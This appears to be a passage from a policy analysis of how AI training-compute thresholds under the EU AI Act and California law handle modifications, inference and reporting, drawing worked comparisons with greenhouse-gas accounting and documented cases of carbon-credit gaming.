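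Their other method compares the two models' answers to individual questions and adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree 80% of the time and chance would produce 60%, their similarity is 0.5. This method is better at detecting changes in a narrow field, but the result depends heavily on the questions used. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the ability scores because general-purpose models do many kinds of work. Those scores could miss a model that improves only in one area, such as designing pathogens.

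Unlike the Commission, Pacchiardi and colleagues would apply the same test whoever made the change. They don't propose a limit because they consider that a policy decision, and they acknowledge that the testing could be moderately burdensome. Regulators could reduce the burden by using compute or the amount of training data as a proxy, but the researchers first want experiments to show how well these predict changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning methods differ in efficiency, so the same change can take very different amounts of compute.

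### Recalculating the base year

Companies that track emissions against a base year face a similar problem when they buy other businesses. Suppose the dairy emitted 1,000 tonnes in its base year, 2020, and later buys a creamery that emitted 40 tonnes in 2020. The dairy's reported emissions rise, although the purchase adds nothing to the atmosphere. Under the GHG Protocol, if the change is significant, the dairy recalculates its 2020 figure as if it had already owned the creamery. It also recalculates the figure after significant changes in method or corrections of errors.

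Each company sets and discloses its own significance threshold. The GHG Protocol gives the example of a California registry that set the threshold at 10% of base-year emissions and counted all changes since the base year together. Under that rule, if the dairy bought three such creameries in different years, each would add 4%, and the third would bring the total to 12%. The dairy would then have to recalculate its base-year emissions as 1,120 tonnes.

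A running total like this would fix the one-third rule's main weakness, that it assesses each firm separately. In the three-firm example, the second firm would bring the additions to 60% of the original model's compute and become a provider. Its model, at 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, could then become the new base. The third firm would have no provider duties, because its modification would be only 19% of that base.

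The burden would fall more heavily on small firms. After the first firm's 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modification of 1.1 × 10^24 would take the total past one-third. That modification would cost about $2 million at $2.50 per chip-hour on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of peak speed, but it could subject the firm to the full duties for a systemic-risk model. The firm would also need compute figures from every company before it. Exempting modifications below 5% of the original would protect this firm, but a long chain of small modifications could then escape the duties.

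Correcting a compute figure can also change which firms have duties. If the original developer lowered its figure from 3 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third line would fall to 8 × 10^24 and all three firms would exceed it. An emissions accountant can restate an old figure without penalising anyone, but a firm that relied on a published compute figure could face new duties when it is corrected. It would be fairer to apply corrections only to later modifications.

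### Adding up the units at one site

The EU's emissions trading system requires large emitters to surrender an allowance for each tonne they emit. It generally covers a site that burns fuel if its equipment can take in more than 20 megawatts of heat from fuel. The operator adds up the capacity of every unit of at least 3 megawatts, so three 8-megawatt boilers bring the site into the system.

The equivalent for AI would add together all the rounds of training that one firm, including its affiliates, applies to the same line of models. This would settle the uncertainty about a single firm making all three modifications, because its combined total would pass one-third in the second round. It wouldn't help if three unrelated firms made the modifications, just as the trading system doesn't add together boilers at unrelated sites.

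The exemption for small units would work badly for compute. Its 3-megawatt limit is 15% of the 20-megawatt threshold, and 15% of the one-third threshold in this case is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm could split its 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP into 20 rounds of 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP and count none of them. Replacing one large boiler with many small ones costs money, but splitting a training run requires little more than saving the model between rounds. Any exemption should therefore apply to the firm's total.

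This rule would cost small firms much less than a running total across companies, since each firm would need only its own records. The rule would mostly burden firms that update a model regularly. A firm that used 1% of the original compute each month would pass one-third in the 34th month, perhaps without making a large change. The trading system lets governments exclude some small emitters if equivalent measures apply to them. A similar provision for AI could let small firms document their changes and run a short set of safety tests instead of meeting the full systemic-risk duties.

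## Inference: compute used after training

Unlike fine-tuning, inference does not change a model's parameters. It can still make the model more capable, because a model that works on a question for longer, or tries it many times, often finds a better answer. Developers also use inference during training, as in reinforcement learning. After release, they run inference continuously to serve customers, mostly for routine requests.

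The thresholds cover some of the inference inside training and none of the rest:

| Use of inference | Counts towards the EU's 10^25? | Counts towards California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts during reinforcement learning | Yes | Probably, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Generating private training data | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | Not mentioned |
| Extra computation per answer after release | No | No |
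| Total service to customers | No | No |

The EU's limit comes from a recital to the AI Act, which covers activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". Erben and colleagues set the same limit because they expect customers, rather than developers, to add computation after release. That reason is weaker when the developer trains the model to reason at length and sells this as a feature.

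It is still unclear whether some of the inference done during training counts. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run one. Its general rule, which counts everything that contributes to capabilities, seems to include the latter.

The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's voluntary code of practice already has a separate line for inference, where a developer describes a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and records how many FLOP it takes. The EU's AI Office can request the figure for itself or for national authorities. But for a fixed number of tokens, the figure depends almost entirely on the model's size. A model with 40 billion parameters needs about 2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^5, or 8 × 10^15 FLOP, to generate 100,000 tokens. The reported figure would be the same whether the model uses 1,000 tokens or 100,000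 to solve a hard problem.

### Buying capability after training

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that extra inference could undermine training thresholds altogether. Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective training compute = pre-training + 0.7 × increase in inference

If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10,000 times the usual inference, the model would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26, although its actual training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold. The 0.7 is uncertain. Ord cites research in which ten times more inference was often worth between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pre-training, which would put the equivalent training compute between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

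AlphaGo Zero shows how large the effect can be in a game. Without search, the trained network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, the same network reached 5,185, far above any human player, with no change in its parameters or training compute.

Language models gain less reliably from extra inference compute. Ord explains that it helps most with tasks that take people a long time and have answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many methods also reach a plateau where more compute adds nothing, but developers have been raising those plateaus quickly. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

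The cost wouldn't stop someone who needed only a few answers. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, one that uses 10,000 times as many takes 10 million tokens, which would cost $150 at $15 per million.

Adding inference compute to training compute wouldn't solve the problem. Ord objects that thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, while a combined total would depend on how someone uses the object. Inference can also improve an answer greatly while adding very little to the total. For the 40-billion-parameter model, generating a 10-million-token answer takes 8 × 10^17 FLOP, about a three-millionth of the 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP needed to train it on 10 trillion tokens. By Ord's rule, that answer could be as good as one from a model trained with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

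Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would cover DeepSeek's R1, whose base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Ord concedes that a second threshold would make the rules more complicated and less clear-cut. It also wouldn't cover a customer who samples an ordinary model 1,000 times and keeps the best answer. And if most developers train their models to reason at length, 10^24 would become the normal threshold.

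Developers can also move the extra inference into training. AlphaGo Zero did this in cycles of 25,000 practice games, with each cycle starting from the network improved in the previous one. Ord estimates that it went through about 1,960 cycles. If the same method worked for language models, the EU's count would include the inference. But Ord warns that the AI Act requires oversight only once a model is deployed, so a company could improve an internal model for a long time without outsiders knowing. However, the Act's non-binding recital on internal use suggests that oversight can apply before deployment.

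### A year of service to customers

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, extend the 6ND formula with a term for service, where T is the number of tokens the model produces over its lifetime:

C ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

If the 40-billion-parameter model produces 10^15 tokens a year, inference uses 2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^15, or 8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 33 times the model's training compute. Inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has produced three times as many tokens as it trained on, which takes 11 days at this rate.

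If this compute counted, the model would cross the EU's threshold after about five weeks and California's after 15 months, without any change to its parameters. An identical model with few customers would never cross either threshold. A model ten times larger that produced a thousandth as many tokens would use 8 × 10^23 FLOP to serve its users, although it might be far more capable.

The total also doesn't show how much computation goes into each answer. A developer could use 10^15 tokens for a trillion answers of 1,000 tokens each or for 100 million answers of 10 million tokens each. The second use is much more likely to let the model do something it couldn't do before, but both take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP by this formula.

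The number of FLOP isn't a good measure of popularity. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) estimates that a 200-person firm's AI use causes 8.5 kilograms of emissions a year, while 50 programmers using AI coding agents cause 2.1 tonnes, about 1,000 times as much per person.

Popularity does matter for some risks. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chatbot with a slight political bias, which could shift public opinion if millions of people used it. They consider such harms less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but almost certainly already happening. A model doesn't have to be especially advanced to cause them. They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, and propose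 that larger providers report monthly users. For these risks, counting users is simpler than counting FLOP and tracks the risk more closely.

The Commission's guidelines don't address whether compute used to serve customers counts toward a new model's total if the developer trains that model on the customers' conversations. Suppose the developer selects the best 1% of the year's answers for training. Because the Commission counts discarded samples of private synthetic data, a literal reading would add all 8 × 10^25 FLOP to the new model's total. But the developer generated those answers to serve customers, not to improve a model, so a more sensible reading would leave out at least the 99% it didn't use.

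### Compute per task

Compute per task is more closely related to capability than total inference compute is, because it measures how much computation went into a single result. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that the accuracy of reasoning models tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. On that pattern, if a tenfold increase in compute raises a score from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% would take another tenfold increase.

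However, a high figure for compute per task can indicate either a stronger or a weaker model. A given model usually gets better results with more compute. But if two models solve the same task equally well, the one that needs less compute is stronger, since it could do more with the same amount. A regulator would therefore need to see how the success rate changes as compute increases.

Token counts understate the compute used for very long answers. The model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and the total compute for this comparison grows with the square of the answer's length. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' formula implies that, for a 40-billion-parameter model with 60 layers, each 8,000 numbers wide, the comparison would add under 1% to the compute for a 1,000-token answer but 60% for a 100,000-token answer.

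### What providers can already record

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 ways of governing inference are to being used. Its evidence is mostly product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Rating | Number | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting tokens and reasoning tokens, rate limits, output filters | Major providers already have the technology in production |
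| Near-term (2–3 years) | 2 | Proof that a model ran inside secure hardware | The hardware exists, but providers don't offer this with their models |
| Needs research (5–10 years) | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer | It takes far too much computation for large models |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy of each request | No provider offers it |

The two token counts are the most useful for a compute rule. All four companies return a usage record with each request, which can list reasoning tokens separately from those in the visible answer. A regulator who also knew how many parameters the model uses for each token could estimate FLOP from these records.

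A "deployable" rating means only that the basic technology is in production. Ansari also considered each measure against 12 combinations of type of evader and skill level. Counting reasoning tokens was adequate in three, partly effective in four, inadequate in one and irrelevant in four. None of the 20 measures was adequate against a state running the model itself, and the ratings don't cover open models on private hardware. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement, since a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five.

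The "speculative" rating for energy seems too pessimistic. Ansari says data centres already have the necessary meters, and Google had published an energy figure for its own prompts a year earlier. The obstacle is that companies don't share the data. Ansari also says the EU's threshold doesn't address inference. That is true of inference after release, but the Commission does count inference used to generate private training data.

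### The use phase in emissions accounting

Emissions accountants keep a product's manufacture separate from its use. Under Scope 3, a carmaker reports emissions from the steel it buys in the category for purchased goods, and emissions from the petrol its customers will burn in the category for the use of sold products. Readers can then distinguish a car that people drive a lot from one whose manufacture emits a lot.

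For AI, the category depends on who runs the model. If the developer runs it, the electricity the developer buys falls under its Scope 2, and customers report the service as a purchase in their Scope 3. If a customer buys a model and runs it on its own servers, the electricity falls under the customer's Scope 2 and the developer's category for sold products.

Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) shows how much the boundary matters even for one prompt. The median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours:

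| Component | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 |
| Other processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 |

A narrower method, similar to those in earlier studies, gave only 0.10. That is less than the AI chips alone use in the full count, so the methods must differ in more than the components they include.

A FLOP count avoids part of this dispute, because idle machines and cooling equipment do none of the model's arithmetic. But the median computation per prompt would be a poor basis for an AI rule. If one prompt in a thousand used 10,000 times as much computation as the rest, the median would hardly change, even though those prompts are the most likely to reveal new capabilities.

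Methods published in 2026 try to estimate the emissions from the inference that customers buy. Llopis-Garcia starts from the tokens on a customer's bill and estimates 0.039 kilograms of emissions per million tokens for a mid-sized model on average world electricity. Emissions vary by a factor of 12 between classes of model and by a factor of 9 between regions. The usual alternative, which multiplies spending by an industry average, gives results 1.7 to 12.3 times higher and can't show whether a customer has switched to a smaller model. Llopis-Garcia hasn't tested the method against metered energy.

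As with training, methods disagree about what to count. Llopis-Garcia includes the final training runs in the 0.039 figure and reports all model development separately. Replacing the final runs with all development would multiply the result by 1.5 to 2.9. Another 2026 method, from Bistline and colleagues, reports training separately at 0.1 kilograms per million tokens. That alone is more than twice Llopis-Garcia's entire figure, although the two may not cover the same training.

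### Spreading training over later requests

Accountants assign each request a share of a model's training emissions by dividing those emissions by the number of requests the model will ever serve. In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a July 2026 paper from Amazon, Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues examine how much reasonable choices can change the result.

The main example is BLOOM, whose total emissions rise from 24.7 tonnes with the narrowest boundary to 123.8 tonnes for the whole project. If the model serves a billion requests, the narrowest boundary gives 0.025 grams per request. If a better model replaces it after only half a billion, counting the whole project gives 0.25 grams per request, ten times as much.

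The choice of functional unit matters even more. A request might be a one-word classification or a 4,000-token conversation, and Bashir and colleagues find that energy per request varies 6 to 25 times within one model. Tokens are easier to compare, but some image and audio models don't use them. Seconds of chip time track resource use best, but customers can't easily interpret them. Multiplying the effects of boundary, unit and lifetime gives a range of 60 to 250 times. Bashir and colleagues call this more than two orders of magnitude, which is true only above 100 times.

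They also calculate how much of each request's emissions comes from training. For a large model with a narrow boundary, the share falls from 94% at 10 million requests a day to 2% at 10 billion, because the same training emissions are divided among more requests.

Dividing training compute by the number of requests would undermine a threshold. The 40-billion-parameter model takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per request over a trillion requests. With ten times as many requests, the figure falls to 2.4 × 10^11, so the most widely used models would seem the smallest. Nobody could calculate the figure before release either, because it depends on future sales.

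ISO 14044 requires accountants comparing two products to use a functional unit that represents the same function at the same quality. This requirement is worth borrowing for inference, where it would mean comparing models on the same tasks at the same success rate instead of on 100,000 tokens of any kind.

### Where inference belongs

Compute used for inference during training should count toward the threshold, because the results of that inference shape the model that the developer releases. The total compute used to serve customers should not be counted toward the threshold or reported separately, since the number of users is a better measure of reach.

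Extra computation per answer should be reported on a separate line from training compute, and the EU's form could collect it with one change. Developers would run a standard set of difficult tasks and report the success rate at, say, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million tokens per task. Suppose two models with the same training compute both solve 20% of the tasks at the lowest setting, but at the highest setting one solves 50% and the other 22%. The Commission would have a reason to examine the first model more closely, and to consider designating it even if its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP.

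The case for building inference into the threshold depends on how stable Ord's figure of 0.7 is. Researchers could estimate it by testing perhaps 30 models with known training compute at several inference budgets, including on tasks related to biological and cyber attacks. If the figure stayed close to 0.7, lawmakers could allow for people who use 100 times the usual inference compute by lowering a 10^26 threshold about 25-fold, to 4 × 10^24. But if it ranged from 0.1 for some models to 0.9 for others, the right reduction would range from 1.6-fold to 63-fold, and regulators would do better to rely directly on the test results.

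## How carbon rules have been gamed

Every boundary for a compute count leaves developers some way to lower the figure without making the model less capable. Many companies and plants have had to publish their carbon figures for years, which provides evidence of how firms respond to such opportunities. Gaming means improving a reported figure without achieving what the figure is supposed to show. Unlike fraud, it need not involve reporting anything false, and it is often lawful.

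### Buying a better figure

Companies can calculate their Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. Since 2015, the GHG Protocol has required companies to report both figures wherever such contracts exist (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026).

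The market-based method lets companies lower their reported emissions by buying renewable energy certificates. A wind farm or dam receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it supplies to the grid, and it can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. Suppose a dairy uses 10,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes for each. Its location-based figure is 4,000 tonnes. If it buys 7,500 certificates at €2 each and applies the grid average to the other 2,500 megawatt-hours, its market-based figure is 1,000 tonnes. The dairy has paid €15,000, or €5 for each tonne of the difference, but it still draws the same amount of power from the same grid.

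Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions* describes a 2022 study in which Anders Bjørn and other researchers examined 115 companies whose climate targets the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) had certified. Between 2015 and 2019, renewable energy certificates rose from 8% to 27% of the energy these companies bought. Their combined Scope 2 emissions fell by 31% with the certificates included, but by only about 10% without them. The larger cut would have kept the companies on SBTi's pathway for limiting warming to 1.5°C, while the smaller one matched only a weaker 2°C pathway that SBTi has since dropped.

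Removing every certificate is a harsh test, because it assumes that none of them led to new wind or solar farms. Lesley Hunter of the American Council on Renewable Energy, an industry group, replied that some do lead to new projects. In a power purchase agreement, for example, a company commits to buying electricity and certificates from a new project for a set period, which can help get the project built.

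Certificates sold on their own probably achieve much less. *Ensuring low-emission electricity purchasing requires a broader systems perspective* reports that about 90% of the certificates companies used in Germany in 2017 came from hydropower, 83% came from generators more than 20 years old, and nearly half came from Norway. Certificate prices have historically been below €3 per megawatt-hour, and an old Norwegian dam would almost certainly have kept running without that income.

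A later study, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (Bjørn, Lund and Brander, 2025), used a milder test, removing only the certificates that would fail stricter rules on distance, generator age and contract type. Across 206 companies, this shrank the combined emissions cut from 21% to 17%. But the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%, probably because many had been only just on track. A few companies did better under the stricter rules because they had replaced weak certificates with ones that would still be valid.

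The closest equivalent in compute accounting is paying someone else to publish data. Suppose a developer uses 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, and a supplier uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate private synthetic data for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. If the developer pays the supplier to make the dataset public, the total falls to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, although the computation and the model are the same. The developer benefits when publication costs less than complying with the legal duties and the data would not help competitors much.

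### The dispute over hourly matching

Companies can currently match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year. If a factory uses 100 megawatt-hours by day and 100 by night, it can buy 200 certificates from a solar farm and report that all its electricity is renewable. With hourly matching, the solar certificates would cover only the daytime use, so the renewable share would be 50%.

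In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed that large organisations match their certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. The electricity behind a certificate would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the buyer. Most organisations would be exempt from the hourly rule, and companies without hourly data could use a standard daily pattern.

The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and the GHG Protocol reports low support for hourly matching. Opposition was strongest among companies and industry groups. Together with consultants, they sent 62% of the responses, while campaign groups and academics sent 13%. Tim Mohin, the GHG Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis, a sustainability news site, that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard". Both accounts could be accurate, since a respondent might want stricter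 rules than today's but not hourly matching.

The two sides disagree about how certificates reduce emissions. The GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the minutes of a 14 July meeting, calls their positions "three pillars" and "market expansion". Supporters of "three pillars" want certificates to match electricity use in time and place and to come from additional clean generation, so that demand pays for new capacity where companies need it. Supporters of "market expansion" want annual matching and few geographical limits, because a simple market attracts more buyers and money.

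The board did not choose between them. In an informal poll, a large majority supported developing two separate market-based measures, each allowing different claims. A working group now has to settle the details, including whether companies must report both. The GHG Protocol is also merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization and plans a joint consultation for the second quarter of 2027 (GHG Protocol, 2026).

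SBTi's new standard will require large energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Trellis reports that the matching itself is optional for now. A company could therefore keep using annual certificates, but it would have to show how much of its night-time electricity they fail to cover.

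### Making waste in order to destroy it

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol, gave projects in developing countries a credit for each tonne of emissions they avoided. Polluters in richer countries could buy the credits and emit more. The most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Because HFC-23 traps so much heat, destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits.

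Officials expected some plants to make extra waste, so they limited how much could earn credits. A plant could earn credits for HFC-23 waste equal to at most 3% of its HCFC-22 refrigerant output, or its lowest yearly ratio of waste to refrigerant from 2000 to 2004 if that was lower. Officials also capped the amount of refrigerant that counted.

These limits removed the reward for exceeding the permitted ratio, but plants still had a strong reason not to go below it. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year with a limit of 3%. If it produces HFC-23 at that limit, it destroys 300 tonnes and earns 3.51 million credits. If it ran more cleanly, at 1.1%, it would destroy 110 tonnes and earn 1.29 million. At €10 a credit, the plant would lose about €22 million a year in credit revenue by running more cleanly.

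Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from registered projects and found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request for new rules from the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, gives detailed plant data from 163 monitoring reports across 19 projects. Two plants each had a monitoring period with no credits because they had already reached their yearly production limit. Both plants' waste ratios were significantly lower in those periods, and one ratio fell to 1.1%.

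Comparing a plant with itself rules out many other explanations, such as differences in equipment, but this comparison covers only two periods. A United Nations panel that reviewed the request agreed with it about the specific cases, but found that some other plants did the opposite. In UNFCCC's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, the panel concluded that the rules might overstate the emissions that plants would have produced without credits, and that it could not accurately identify which plants this applied to.

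The evidence from Russia is more dramatic and comes from Joint Implementation, a separate Kyoto programme in which the host country had much more control over supervision. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a 2015 study by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss of plants that destroyed HFC-23 and another powerful greenhouse gas, SF6. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful production before crediting to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, without a matching rise in useful production. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits.

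### Why regulators might still pay

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Calel (2011) argues that better production limits would not solve the problem, because a regulator may have good reason to give credits to a project it never wanted. Calel shows this with a two-step game in which a firm decides whether to start a polluting project, and then the regulator decides whether to award credits for cleaning it up.

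Suppose a firm's project would emit 100,000 tonnes, or 5,000 tonnes with equipment that costs €100,000. Credits are worth €10 each, and the firm's best alternative to the project emits nothing.

| Outcome | Firm's profit | Project's emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses the alternative | €1 million | 0 |
| Firm starts the project, no credits | €900,000 | 100,000 |
| Firm starts the project, regulator awards credits | €1.75 million | 5,000 |

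Without credits, the firm would choose the alternative, which emits nothing. But if it starts the project, the regulator can cut the project's emissions by 95,000 tonnes by awarding credits. The firm expects this and starts the project, which then emits 5,000 tonnes. The firm can sell the 95,000 credits to companies that use them to emit more. Calel finds that the incentive to start such a project is strongest when cleaning up is cheap and effective and the firm bears little of the harm from its pollution.

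The game fits HFC-23 only partly, because the rules excluded new plants, though existing plants could still choose to produce more or stay open longer. Calel also doubted that the regulator could credibly refuse credits. But the CDM's board had suspended the crediting method in 2010, and the EU banned the credits from its carbon market from 2013, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues (Newsletter #14)* (2011). By late 2010, however, these 19 projects had received 52% of all the credits the programme had issued.

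An exemption for safety training could lead to a similar result in AI. Once a developer has a model just below a threshold, a regulator would probably rather exempt further safety training than discourage it. A developer that expected this could plan to train up to the threshold and do the rest of the training as exempt "safety" work. The developer would benefit whenever the exempt training also added capability, as preference training did for Tülu 405B.

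The HFC-23 rules also resemble the EU's one-third rule for modified models, because both use a past figure to set an allowance. Suppose a company uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model. If training the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company exceeds the one-third limit of 10^25 and normally becomes a provider. If the original developer reports 3.6 × 10^25 instead, the limit rises to 1.2 × 10^25 and the company stays below it. The 20% difference is within the Commission's 30% margin for estimates. The original developer would lose little by choosing the higher estimate, since its model is above the systemic-risk threshold either way, and it might gain a customer.

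### Whether the errors cancelled out

HFC-23 credits may have done less harm than the plant data suggest. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, examined 12 projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013. They counted both the credits that plants received without reducing emissions and the reductions for which plants received no credits. They found that the two were likely nearly equal, so the projects had little effect on net emissions.

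A plant could be credited too little because the credits used a late-1990s figure for HFC-23's warming effect, 11,700 times that of carbon dioxide, while a later estimate was 14,800. In the earlier example, the plant earns 3.51 million credits at the 3% limit. If its waste rate would have been about 2.4% without the programme, destroying that waste prevents 3.51 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by the later estimate, so the low warming figure offsets the overstated waste rate. If the rate would have been 1.1%, the true reduction is only 1.63 million tonnes, and the plant receives more than twice the credits it should.

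The answer therefore depends mainly on how cleanly plants would have run without credits, which researchers can observe only in the few periods when credits were unavailable. Munnings and colleagues also assume that the plants would not have installed the destruction equipment without the programme. They consider this highly likely because the equipment cost about $13.6 million and they found no government requirement to install it. Their result doesn't cover the Russian plants, whose crediting methods were significantly different.

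Errors that cancel out would be less useful for compute thresholds than for carbon rules. The atmosphere responds to total emissions, so an extra credit at one plant can offset a missing credit at another. But if a regulator overcounts one model's compute and undercounts another's, it may impose duties on the wrong developer and miss the model it should have examined.

### Running just up to a line

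The HFC-23 data also show firms keeping close to a regulatory limit. Before crediting began, waste ratios ranged from 1.64% to 5.44% and often varied from year to year. Carbon Market Watch found that during crediting, 11 of the 17 projects that had received credits ran at or just above their own limits. One plant was below its limit at first and above it in every later report.

The crediting rules also affected when plants produced refrigerant. One Chinese plant made about 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached the amount it could earn credits for that year. It then slowed or stopped production until 1 May, when the next crediting year began.

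The UNFCCC panel suggested more innocent explanations for some of this. A plant might schedule its yearly maintenance for after it reaches the limit. Demand for the refrigerant was also far higher than the amount eligible for credits, so plants were probably not making it only to obtain the waste. These points help explain the production pattern, but not why so many plants kept their waste ratios close to the limit. The panel concluded that credits strongly discouraged plants from reducing waste further.

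A developer could do something similar by ending a training run just before a threshold. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how far the planned run would have gone past the threshold. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, reducing a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would raise the model's prediction error by only 1.6%, not much more than the variation they expect by chance. Reducing a run from 2 × 10^26 FLOP to the same level would raise it by 11%. Stopping early is therefore useful mainly to a developer whose run would only just have crossed the threshold.

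Staying below a compute threshold may also bring a smaller reward than the HFC-23 credits did. A developer that stays below 10^26 FLOP avoids some legal duties but receives no payment. If it has already trained another model above the threshold, it remains a frontier developer in California and avoids only the duties attached to the new model. The incentive is stronger for a company about to train its first frontier model. It is also stronger under the EU's rules, where the duties for a systemic-risk model are heavier.

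### Moving emissions to another company or state

A dairy can lower its Scope 1 figure by selling its lorries and hiring a haulier, and a manufacturer can lower its own by selling a polluting plant and buying the same parts from the new owner.

*Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) reports a similar pattern in sales of industrial plants. The study used US Environmental Protection Agency data on pollution in general, not only greenhouse gases (Gies College of Business, 2025). Firms under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to firms under less pressure, and the buyers tended to be the sellers' suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners. Pollution did not fall after the sales. The sellers promoted their environmental policies to investors, received better sustainability ratings and had lower compliance costs.

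Firms choose which plants to sell, so the study can't rule out every other reason for a sale. But in a brief for the Cato Institute, Duchin and colleagues report that most of these effects appeared only in sales of polluting plants. If these effects were normal results of selling any factory, they should have appeared in other sales too.

Firms can also move production without selling anything. California's carbon market began in 2013 and covers industrial sites that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year. *Real effects of climate policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) compares changes at Californian plants after the market began with changes at plants elsewhere in the United States. According to Fisher College of Business's *Cap-and-trade, but at what cost?*, the data cover 2,806 plants and 511 listed firms from 2010 to 2015.

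Firms with limited access to finance moved output and emissions from California to other states where they had similar plants with spare capacity. Firms with easier access to finance didn't do this, but they didn't reduce their total emissions either. The data cover only the first three years of the market and leave out electricity companies and unlisted firms, so they may not show how industry responded over a longer period.

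If a law covers every model sold in a market, moving chips to another state or country would not change a developer's compute count, because the total is the same wherever the training happens. Moving work to another company is more likely to lower it. Suppose a developer plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a teacher model and 2 × 10^25 on the student it will release. A whole-project count gives 3.2 × 10^26. If a partner company trains the teacher and sells its outputs to the developer, a count limited to the developer's own compute gives a little more than 2 × 10^25.

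This benefits the developer only if the rule counts just the company's own compute and the developer trusts its partner with a valuable model. The plant sales suggest that such partners are not hard to find, since many of the buyers already did business with the seller. The developer would gain little under the Commission's guidelines, which already exclude a teacher model's training compute.

### Lawful choices and false reports

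Researchers can often show that a reported figure is misleading without showing that anyone broke the law. Kollmuss said of the Russian plants that "as researchers we can not prove the fraud" (The Daily Star, *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*). The data showed that production changed when credits became available, but not what managers intended or whether they had broken any rule. The UN panel considered only whether the crediting method was accurate and treated the plants' conduct as outside its remit.

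The panel also found that the rules did not stop a plant from measuring the HFC-23 in its waste several times and reporting the most profitable result. This would be close to the boundary between gaming and fraud. Every measurement might be genuine, but choosing the highest would still bias the total.

The same distinction applies to compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, some ways to lower a count appear lawful, while others require a false statement:

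| Conduct | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Ending a run just below 10^25 FLOP | Lawful |
| Publishing a synthetic dataset so that its compute no longer counts | Apparently lawful |
| Making several estimates within the permitted margin and reporting the lowest | Apparently lawful, but misleading |
| Leaving out compute used to generate private synthetic data | A false count |
| Reporting a run as abandoned although the released model inherits its parameters | A false count |

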